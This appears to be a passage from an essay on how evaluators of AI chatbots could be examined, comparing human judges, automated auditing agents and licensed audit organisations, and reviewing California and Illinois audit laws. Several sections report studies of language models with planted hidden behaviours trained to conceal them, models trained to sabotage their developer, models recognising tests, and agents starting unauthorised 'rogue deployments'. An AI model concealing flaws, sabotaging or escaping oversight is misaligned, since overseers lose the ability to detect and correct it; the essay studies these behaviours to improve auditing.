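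In *The Turing Game*, Michal Lewandowski and colleagues propose first finding out which people excel at telling humans from machines, and then testing chatbots against those people. They write that, as far as they know, all earlier work on Turing-style tests assumes an average judge. The paper appears in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and intend).

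In their online game, two humans and a chatbot talk in one group for as long as the humans like. Each human tries to identify the machine while helping the other human to do the same, and the humans win only if both are right. Every player has a score, which is roughly

(recent wins + 11) / (recent losses + 11),

so that a newcomer starts at 1 and a player with 20 wins and 5 losses has about 1.9. When the team rates a chatbot, it weights each game by how far both players' scores exceed 1. A game between two players at 1.9 counts 81 times as much as a game between two players at 1.1, and a game with a newcomer counts for nothing.

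Humans won 76% of the games that ended in a clear win or loss. Weighting games by player rank cut the win ratio of a chatbot called AllTalker from 24.7% to 11.7%. This suggests that skilled judges are about twice as hard to fool, but some of the drop may come from the ranking method. The team used the same games to help rank both players and chatbots, so players rank highly partly because chatbots lost to them. A player's results also depend on their partner's skill, since a good judge loses whenever the other human guesses wrong. The team describes the results as preliminary and the number of games as small.

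Still, of these proposals, this one comes closest to examining judges. It tests people against a known answer and gives more weight to those who do well. Unlike certification, it has no pass mark, and it tests whether people can identify a machine, which is a different skill from finding its failures. The paper does call for certification, but of AI systems.

It is unclear whether judges can be chosen by their background, because the evidence that background predicts skill at identifying chatbots is mixed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports on a three-player experiment with 284 participants in which age, self-reported knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent relationship with accuracy. Self-described experience was also a poor guide to accuracy in the chats run by Rahimov and colleagues. However, Lewandowski and colleagues cite an earlier online test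 in which people familiar with language models detected GPT-4 more often. These results concern identifying chatbots rather than finding their failures, and people's own descriptions of their knowledge are a poor measure of it. A pharmacist's training is a better guide to whether they can spot wrong doses, but a hospital that wants to know how many a particular pharmacist would catch will have to test that pharmacist.

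The argument from clean reports supports examining evaluators first and then having them test the machines. It doesn't support examining people in place of testing machines, and none of these proposals would do that. A certificate describes the evaluator, so it is no evidence that a chatbot is safe if the evaluator hasn't looked at it.

### Can anyone say who is qualified?

One objection to this approach comes from the philosopher Ned Block's argument, made against the Turing test, that behaviour alone can't show that a machine thinks. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes his example of a gigantic lookup table that stores the first few minutes of every likely conversation. The table could hold a sensible conversation by looking up each reply, but most people would not call that thinking.

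Simple tricks fool some judges, so a defender of the Turing test will want a better judge, perhaps someone who can tell real intelligence from a clever imitation. But to pick that person, we would already need to know which machines are really intelligent. Block objects that nobody can specify a qualified judge without making the definition of intelligence circular, since it would define intelligence as whatever a qualified judge recognises, and a qualified judge as someone who recognises intelligence.

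This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define intelligence by a judge's verdict. It is much less serious for finding failures, because people can often confirm a failure without relying on the person who found it. Anyone with a calculator can check that 34,957 and 70,764 make 105,721, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case cited in a brief exists. It may have taken an unusually suspicious reader to look the case up, but others don't need that talent to confirm the result. An examiner can therefore define a good evaluator as someone who finds failures of this kind, and confirm the failures independently.

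The reply weakens as failures become harder to confirm. Chaudhri's lawyers also filed briefs that misrepresented principles of law, and two competent lawyers might disagree about whether a given sentence does that. In the evaluation of ChatGPT Health, three physicians used their judgement to set the answer key for urgency. Someone had to decide that they were the right people to ask, so a little of Block's circle remains. An examiner can reduce it by using only cases on which independent experts agree, but that leaves out the hard cases, where a good evaluator would be most useful.

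Evaluators can also show that the answer key is wrong. Testlio, a software-testing company, advises that when testers keep disagreeing, the people in charge should check whether the scoring rules are clear before trying to make the testers agree. It adds that comparing testers' scores with an expected answer sometimes exposes a mistake in the expected answer. The advice is sensible, though it comes from a vendor's experience and not a controlled study. It is somewhat circular, because the examiner uses the key to identify good evaluators and then listens to them about errors in the key. This does little harm if few items are disputed and the examiner settles them by checking the evidence instead of counting votes.

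A harder problem is that an examination can only contain known failures. Unknown failures may be harder to find, which could be why nobody has found them. An evaluator who catches 90% of the known failures might catch only 60% of the unknown ones. If the hospital started with even odds of a failure, the chance of one after a clean report would then be 29%, but the hospital would believe it was 9%. Confirming each failure independently does not close this gap.

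### Who examines the examiners?

If an evaluator's judgment deserves little trust until an examiner has tested the evaluator, then the examiner seems to need testing too, as does whoever tests the examiner, and so on without end.

Certifying evaluators doesn't require an endless series of better evaluators, because setting the examination takes a different skill from passing it. An examiner who changes ten correct doses in an AI system's answers to wrong ones knows where the failures are without having to spot them. Other people can check the examiner's work by comparing the altered answers with the originals.

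Examiners can still run the examination badly. They may plant failures that are much easier to find than real ones, or fail to notice that some of the answers they present as sound are wrong. They may also have reasons to pass too many people, especially if candidates pay the fees. Checking the planted failures won't show whether the examination as a whole resembles the work evaluators do.

The best way to check whether a certificate is informative is to see how well its holders do afterwards. Suppose that 50 certified evaluators and 50 uncertified ones with similar backgrounds test a new chatbot before its release. Over the next year, users report failures, and a separate team confirms which are real and were already present during the test. If the certified evaluators had found 60% of these failures and the others 30%, the certificate would be informative regardless of who had examined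 the examiners. It wouldn't be if both groups had found 30%, however closely the examiners were supervised. This comparison would be slow and expensive, and users won't find every failure, but it would test evaluators partly on failures that no examiner had thought of.

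## The case for replacing human judges with machines

Certification could identify the best human evaluators, but it couldn't raise the limits of human ability. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) accepts that selection, training and practice produce better judges. But he expects those judges to plateau because people have limited mental resources and motivation, while the systems they judge keep improving. He therefore wants machines to replace people, both as the standard that AI has to match and as the judges of whether it does.

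### Where human judges run out

Hernández-Orallo's objection to the human standard is easiest to see in image recognition. People labelled the pictures in CIFAR10, a popular test collection, and a program scores a point each time it gives the same label. A program that outscores the average person agrees with the labellers more often than that person does, but the test can't show that it recognizes images better than the labellers. He contrasts this with diagnosing brain cancer, where the answer key can record whether each patient developed cancer within five years, regardless of what the doctors predicted. That test could show that a program was better than every doctor.

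Hernández-Orallo calls his objection to human judges the "cognitive-judge problem". A test needs someone to produce the question, something to solve it and someone to verify the answer, and any of these jobs can be the hardest. It takes effort to design a small maze that will defeat a robot, but anyone can see whether the robot got out. When the task is to translate a poem, much of the difficulty is in judging the translation. Producing questions corresponds roughly to probing, and verifying answers to spotting. When verification is hard, people usually do it, and their verdicts are subjective, inconsistent and slow to collect. Hernández-Orallo expects these problems to get worse as AI takes on harder tasks.

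People can still be useful judges of a system that outperforms them. Hernández-Orallo points out that a listener can recognise a good musician without being able to play. He uses the example to argue that a machine judge need not be as capable as the system it tests, but it applies equally well to human judges. A nurse who knows less about drug interactions than a chatbot can still look up one it describes. His argument for replacing human judges is strongest where people can neither produce a hard enough question nor check the answer.

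The evidence he had in 2020 that machines would judge better was also fairly weak. He cited programs that estimate people's personalities from their social network activity more accurately than other people do. The result is impressive, but it concerns judging people, and a program that does this well could still miss a wrong dose.

### Turing testing and adversarial testing

Hernández-Orallo based his two schemes on generative adversarial networks, a method of training two programs against each other. A generator produces imitations, such as pictures of birds, and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. When the discriminator makes a mistake, training corrects the discriminator and rewards the generator, so both tend to improve.

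In what Hernández-Orallo calls Turing testing, the discriminator is the valuable part because it becomes the judge, whereas developers usually want the generator. The discriminator questions a real player and an imitator, chooses each question based on the answers so far, and learns from its mistakes when told which player was which.

Adversarial testing doesn't involve imitation. A machine tester questions a single system and tries to measure how capable it is, much as some computerised exams give a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The tester learns most from questions that the system has about a 50% chance of getting right, because the results of very easy or very hard questions are predictable. To choose such questions, the tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how well people do.

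An evaluator looking for failures has a slightly different aim. If a medical chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 answers, the evaluator wants to find that answer, and questions the chatbot is equally likely to get right or wrong may not reveal it. But Hernández-Orallo also counts a failure as informative when the tester expected the system to answer correctly. He gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which named Queen Elizabeth I when asked who was president of the United States in 1600. A tester that keeps looking for such mistakes would be doing an evaluator's job.

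### How well automated auditors find planted failures

Most machine judges now in use are simpler than either scheme. A language model follows written instructions to rate another system's output for a property such as helpfulness or toxicity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists efficiency, scale and repeatability as the usual reasons for using a model instead of a person. A hospital could have a model read every answer its chatbot gives, which no team of pharmacists could do.

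Unlike these judges, which only spot failures, automated auditing agents also probe the system under test, choosing their own questions. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three that the company built in 2025. One red-teams a model by holding hundreds of conversations with it in parallel, and it found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found unplanted behaviours, including a tendency for Anthropic's Claude models to drift into spiritual themes. Another agent writes evaluations for a behaviour that a researcher names, and 88% of its evaluations measured what they were supposed to.

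The third agent had the hardest task, which was to investigate a model and identify its hidden flaw. According to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, it succeeded 13% of the time in a single run and 42% of the time when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. A hospital that relied on one run would usually miss the flaw, but it could repeat a machine's investigation far more often than a person's.

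*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. The researchers planted each of 14 undesirable behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring one country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations in which an assistant showed it, and others from 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved that way. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

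The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The team told it that each model it audited had a planted behaviour, but not which one. After a fixed amount of work, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched. The team repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations, which would probably be impractical with human auditors.

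The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only an ordinary chat window. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, then had the target continue them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. This can reveal what the assistant has learned to hide. Some tools made the agent worse. One that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%.

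Success also depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. An auditor's score therefore means little without a description of what the examiner planted and how.

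The tools also missed different problems. When the agent could read reports from Petri, Anthropic's automated red-teaming tool, it recognised a model that deferred too much to its users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the reports. But it recognised a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version of Petri, whose standard scenarios mostly gave the target model a chance to commit sabotage. Anthropic released a second version in January 2026, with 70 new scenarios and changes to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

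Every model in the main test had a planted behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses, so these success rates don't show how often it would accuse a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but five models are very few. An auditor who catches half of all saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The team had also not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Because a person took part, the study is better evidence for using agents to help human evaluators than for replacing them.

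### Machines as interrogators

Several experiments have compared people and machines directly, but at telling humans from AI rather than at finding failures. One of them, *Inverse Turing Bench*, used 557 pairs of conversations from the three-player experiment with 284 participants. In each pair, one conversation is between a human interrogator and a person, the other is between a human interrogator and a chatbot, and the machine judge has to say which is which. Some of the chatbots had instructions to play an introverted student.

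| Judge | All pairs | Chatbot without persona | Chatbot with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The best language models did much better than the people, even against the persona. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the people, who had to think of questions and hold two conversations in five minutes. The models read the finished transcripts, so they could use the questions the interrogators had already asked. They also came out later than the chatbots they were judging, and may have seen text from those chatbots in training.

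Weaker models did badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing, although it also powered the AuditBench agent that found more than half of the planted behaviours with its best tool. The tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but a hospital couldn't predict one result from the other.

The persona fooled both people and language models, so a hospital that added a machine judge to a human one might get a second judge with the same weakness. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, scored higher than any of them, at 89%, and the persona made little difference to it. However, it scored only 59% against ELIZA, the 1960s program, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. GPTZero has learned the patterns of modern language models, and ELIZA doesn't write like one. GPTZero might also miss a wrong dose, which may leave no such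 pattern in the wording.

Machines did much worse with speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking to nine voice systems and mixed these recordings with conversations between people and conversations made with synthetic voices. In an online game, 397 people judged whether a speaker was human and were right 73% of the time. Nine general-purpose AI models averaged 45% on the same task, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

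Gemini's 63% accuracy was lower than the 67% a judge would have scored by answering "machine" every time, since about two-thirds of the test recordings contained a machine voice. Several of the models leaned heavily towards answering "human". GPT-4o's audio model called nearly everything human, so it recognised 96% of the conversations between people but only 27% of those with a voice system and fewer than 1% of the synthetic ones. This is the opposite of the mistake Turing's embarrassed juror made, and an overall accuracy score does not reveal either one.

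Li and colleagues then trained a judge for this task. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the nine models, which had scored 42%. They taught it to rate 18 features of a conversation, such as rhythm, breathing sounds and excessive agreement, and combined the ratings in a simple formula. The new judge was right 96% of the time. It also did well on recordings from other collections, though none of those included a person talking to a live voice system. The poor results for off-the-shelf judges may therefore be due more to a lack of training for the task than to the limits of what machines can do. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may not do as badly.

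In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of GPT models. They collected human answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstanding, and paired each with a GPT model's answer. A judge saw both answers and had to pick out either the AI's or the human's. GPT-4 judged GPT-4's answers, GPT-5 judged GPT-5's, and 3,824 people judged one pair each.

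The scores below are *d*′ scores, which measure how well a judge can tell two things apart after correcting for any habit of picking the first or second answer. Guessing gives zero, and a judge who is consistently wrong gets a negative score. With the number of judgements in this experiment, the highest possible score was about 2.6.

| Judge | Source of AI answers | Asked to find the AI answer | Asked to find the human answer |
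|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 got a negative score because its own answers were longer than the human ones, and it tended to choose the longer answer whether the instructions asked for the AI's or the human's. Running GPT-4 nearly 2,000 times didn't make its judgments more accurate, because it kept making the same mistake.

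By the time of GPT-5, the machine was far ahead of human judges. People had become worse at the task, partly because they still treated long answers as a sign of AI when length no longer distinguished AI answers from human ones. More frequent chatbot users relied on better clues, at least when looking for the AI answer. A human judge's skill can evidently go out of date within one or two generations of models, which is another argument for making certificates expire.

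GPT-5 was less reliable at explaining its choices. For example, its explanations listed detail and an analytical tone as signs of AI, even though it chose as if they were signs of a human. People described their own methods more accurately. The difference would matter a great deal if a hospital had to rely on the judge's explanation, but it matters less when the judge reports a specific failure that other people can check.

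None of these experiments measured the ability to find failures. Zhao and colleagues removed every incorrect answer before judging, so that nobody could identify the source from its mistakes. The experiments do show that general conclusions about machine judges go out of date quickly. On Inverse Turing Bench, a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 48%, while GPT-5.5 scored 76%, and developers have since released stronger models than any tested in the three experiments.

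### The errors in human labels

Before trusting a machine judge, developers usually check whether it agrees with people. Several people rate the same outputs, and the developers combine the ratings into one label for each output, then choose the judge that matches the most labels. If nobody has tested the raters, their mistakes become part of the standard used to measure the judge.

Suppose 20 out of 100 chatbot answers contain failures, and the human labellers overlook 8 of them. A machine that finds all 20 and raises no false alarms will agree with the labels on 92 answers. A machine that overlooks the same 8 will agree on all 100. Developers who compare the machines by their agreement with the labels would choose the second one and see no sign of the failures it overlooks.

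Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this is a widespread weakness in work on machine judges. Agreement with human judgement is good evidence only if the human judgement was sound, and researchers have often collected it carelessly. In one well-known dataset, people rated summaries of news articles for qualities such as fluency on a five-point scale. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three projects that used these ratings to check machine judges. One gave its judge a different definition of fluency and a three-point scale. The second added a confusing reference to "disfluency", a speech disorder, and the third gave no definition. All three compared their results with the same human ratings, although the people and the machines had answered different questions.

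They also doubt that machine judges are as cheap as they look, because the usual comparison is between the price of running a model and the wages of human raters, which leaves out environmental and social harms. For a hospital with one chatbot, the cost of checking the judge may well matter more. If pharmacists have to review 1,000 of the judge's verdicts before anyone can trust it, the hospital saves less than the price per answer suggests.

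Some items have no single correct label. Guerdan and colleagues consider raters who must answer yes or no when asked whether a comment is toxic, even though either answer is defensible. Two raters may see the comment the same way but answer differently because one habitually says yes in such cases and the other says no. The usual test would record this as a disagreement. It could also reward a machine for matching people's habits in doubtful cases.

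One study suggests asking raters to choose every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option, and then comparing the machine with the full range of human opinion. In a test of five commercial language models judging online comments for toxicity, the model that the usual agreement test selected performed 34% worse than the one this method selected.

This is an improvement where people disagree for good reasons, but it doesn't deal with the 8 failures that all the labellers overlooked. Guerdan and colleagues allow for raters' mistakes in their mathematics, but they assume for simplicity that every rater has the same error rates, whereas the case for examining evaluators rests on the suspicion that these rates differ a lot. So even a hospital that wants machines to do the judging has a reason to examine the people who write the labels.

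### Planted failures as an answer key

Defenders of machine judges can reply that planted failures make human labels unnecessary, since whoever planted them already knows the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues scored their agent this way. Human ratings helped train the purpose-built speech judge, but the final test compared its verdicts with a record of who or what had been speaking, not with people's opinions, so it could do better than the people.

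This is a good reply, and I think it defeats the strongest version of the dependence problem.

A test that uses planted failures depends on the models actually having them, and they may not. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used for comparison. Only 7 passed.

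Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so the problem may be smaller in their main results. But an unreliable answer key can badly distort a score. An auditor that found the behaviour in all 7 models that passed the check and in none of the other 6 would have a hit rate of 54% against the key, even though it had missed nothing that the check could confirm.

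A person or a model also has to decide whether an auditor's description matches the planted behaviour. In AuditBench, a language model did this, so one machine judge was marking another. The test therefore still requires some judgement, though matching a guess to a known answer is much easier than finding the answer, and people could check a sample of the marks.

Planted failures would work just as well for examining people. The AuditBench agent's basic tools were the same as those in an ordinary chat window, so a human evaluator could investigate the same models and make the same number of guesses, ten. If the examiner added some models without planted failures, the results would show whether the person or the machine had the better hit rate and false-alarm rate, and whether they missed the same failures. If they missed different ones, a hospital might do better using both.

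The hospital probably couldn't set this examination itself. Sheshadri and colleagues could plant behaviours in Llama because Meta lets people download and retrain it. A hospital that rents a commercial chatbot can change some of the doses in the chatbot's saved answers to test whether evaluators spot the errors, but it usually can't retrain the chatbot to hide a flaw. For that, it would need help from the developer or from an outside organisation with the necessary access and skill.

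## The case for licensing evaluation organisations instead of individuals

A hospital that can't examine its chatbot from the inside has to rely on the developer, or on an outside organisation that the developer has given access. Even excellent evaluators in that organisation can test only what the developer shows them, for as long as the developer allows. Some people therefore want the law to set conditions for evaluation organisations instead of testing the individuals who work for them. They argue that evaluation is team work, and that it fails more often from a lack of access, independence or time than from a lack of individual skill.

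### Too little time and too little access

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, got four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. The standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and describes 20 business days or more as often necessary. Certifying SecureBio's staff would not have given them more time.

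Other evaluators describe the same pressure. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says this happens because the companies can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they should be. Evaluators naturally want more time, and these accounts don't show how many failures a longer evaluation would have found. But four days leave little room to design a test, run it and follow up on anything odd.

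More time won't help much if the evaluator can't see the relevant part of the system. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, points out that anyone can check whether a calculator adds two numbers correctly. But someone who sees only the decisions of a college admissions algorithm can hardly work out how much weight it gives to essays or grades.

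*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It grades audits rather than auditors, using four levels of assurance that range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the work, which has 47 co-authors, as the founding framework of AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026.

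Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than evaluators had received in earlier projects. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. An evaluator with only the public chatbots would have had little basis for judging the companies' internal agents. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluation organisation, warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to check rigorous claims about whether people could lose control of an AI system.

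Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Details of a model's design could help competitors or attackers, and someone has to supervise the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer. Anthropic proposed a different balance in June 2026, under which evaluators would have to keep trade and security secrets but could otherwise publish almost anything, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

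The claim that evaluation is team work also has good support. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, helped write guidelines on AI evaluation for policymakers. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that these guidelines call for experts in subjects such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. They also recommend examining the incentives inside AI companies, which takes another kind of knowledge. Someone could pass an excellent exam in spotting wrong doses and still be able to do only a small part of this work.

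### Evaluators who want to be invited back

A developer can influence an evaluation without interfering in it, because it decides whom to invite next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to her that they hold back in the hope of another invitation, and she wonders what they avoid saying. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) criticised AI companies for also evaluating their own models and deciding which failures matter and what the public should know about them.

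An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if AI companies don't pay it. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

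Evaluators with more access can also be less independent. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. They should see far more than SecureBio could in four days. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release.

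Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the risk to the rating of bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid agencies to rate how safe their bonds were and could effectively shop for the rating they wanted, so a strict agency could lose business to a more lenient one.

Developers shopping for a favourable verdict would be a problem even if every evaluator were honest and skilled. Suppose a chatbot has a serious failure, and five evaluators each have a 90% chance of finding it and err independently. If the developer hires one of them, the chance of a clean report is 10%. If it hires all five separately and publishes only the most favourable report, that chance rises to 41%. A hospital that initially put the chance of a failure at 50% would think a clean report had lowered it to 9%, when the true figure was 29%. If each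 evaluator had only a 60% chance of finding the failure, the chance of a clean published report would be 92%, and the report would be almost worthless.

All five evaluators could pass an exam with a hit rate of 90%, and the developer could still choose which report the public sees. Someone has to stop the developer from doing that, which examining the evaluators wouldn't do.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. They included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories urged AI companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports, disclose conflicts of interest and take meaningful steps to reduce them. They also suggested that each company give several evaluation groups the same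 access as its own safety staff.

Together, these requests would make the failure more likely to become public. If five evaluators can each publish whatever they find, and do so, the failure stays hidden only if all five miss it. If each has a 60% chance of finding it, that happens about 1% of the time, unless they share a blind spot. However, the companies remain free to ignore the letter's requests.

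Siegel-Singh's remedy is for companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Tech Policy Press published a more detailed proposal, in which the companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start.

If fees were pooled, an evaluator that offended one developer would not necessarily lose its income. But it could still lose access to that developer's models, as METR's position shows, unless the law also gave it a right to test them. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers, so if it ran the fund, it might favour evaluators that the whole industry finds agreeable. The proposal would help most if someone outside the industry chose the evaluator for each job.

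A rule that demanded complete independence, excluding everyone who had ever worked for an AI company or had friends there, would exclude many of the people most likely to find a failure. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the licensing of evaluation organisations, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, added that people with the necessary expertise have probably come into contact with the companies during their careers.

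### What California requires of an evaluator

California's two new laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deal with conflicts of interest in some detail but do much less about skill. CIO Dive noted that businesses could already seek independent tests of their AI.

A California law, Assembly Bill (AB) 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A person hired by a hospital to check a chatbot's answers for wrong doses might not be doing a covered audit, and so might not have to register.

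A registered auditor can be a company or an individual, and must give the agency a business name, contact details, a list of the laws under which it conducts audits and a short description of its services. It must list any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds, but it doesn't need to hold any. It must also supply its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

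The last item comes closest to requiring evidence that the auditor can find failures. An auditor who claimed to find 90% of planted failures would have to describe the basis for that figure, but would have nothing to describe without such a claim. The law also sets no pass mark. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on independence are more specific:

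- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.
- An auditor may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the company.
- An individual may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.
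- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier draft of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from accepting one only until their part in the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for an offer soon afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

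The law requires an auditor to make sure that the people assigned to an audit "collectively possess" the knowledge, skills and abilities to do it well, including any specialist expertise. This fits the argument that evaluation is teamwork, because no one member has to know everything. But the auditor judges its own staff, so a firm that doesn't know its pharmacist misses 70% of wrong doses could sincerely conclude that it had met the requirement.

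Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, which cover competence and due care as well as objectivity. They have long experience of auditing, and a board can discipline them. But they qualify by showing that they know accounting, and the law doesn't require them to show that they can recognise a failure in an AI system.

AB 1405 does improve audit reports. They must describe the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that nobody assessed and any important gaps in the auditor's access. If SecureBio's evaluation had come under this law, readers would have learned about missing evidence from the report itself. Auditors must keep supporting documents for at least ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to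 correct the problem.

The other law, Senate Bill (SB) 813, creates a higher status called an independent verification organisation. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), this is an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an applicant can demonstrate this expertise.

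The law only partly specifies how the agency should judge applicants. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check the application. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. A company may pay for its own assessment at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

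That last rule prevents the crudest way of buying a favourable evaluation, but a developer can still pay a strict evaluator in full and hire a more lenient one the next year. This is the part of the bond-rating problem that worries Siegel-Singh.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires evaluators to find planted failures, but the agency could add such a test without new legislation. Under SB 813 it could decide that an organisation demonstrates expertise by finding known failures, and under AB 1405 it can adopt further professional standards on competence.

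SB 813 is also weaker than its subject suggests. It doesn't require developers to hire a verification organisation. An early version would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit that met the applicable standard as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. This change was sensible, because the defence would have protected developers based on certificates from organisations that nobody had tested.

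Newsom has also assembled a group of experts, who are due to report in November 2026. They will recommend whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

### Illinois, Europe and voluntary promises

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. MINT reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of whether they comply with the law and publish summaries of them.

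The California committee described the Illinois bill shortly before Pritzker signed it. The bill requires annual audits and gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any serious departures from the law and disclose conflicts of interest. It must also name the individuals involved and carry the lead auditor's signature, but the committee's account mentions no requirement that these individuals have shown they can find failures.

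| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main date | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Audits compulsory from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has a duty | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit | The state agency; no developer has to hire a verification organisation | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
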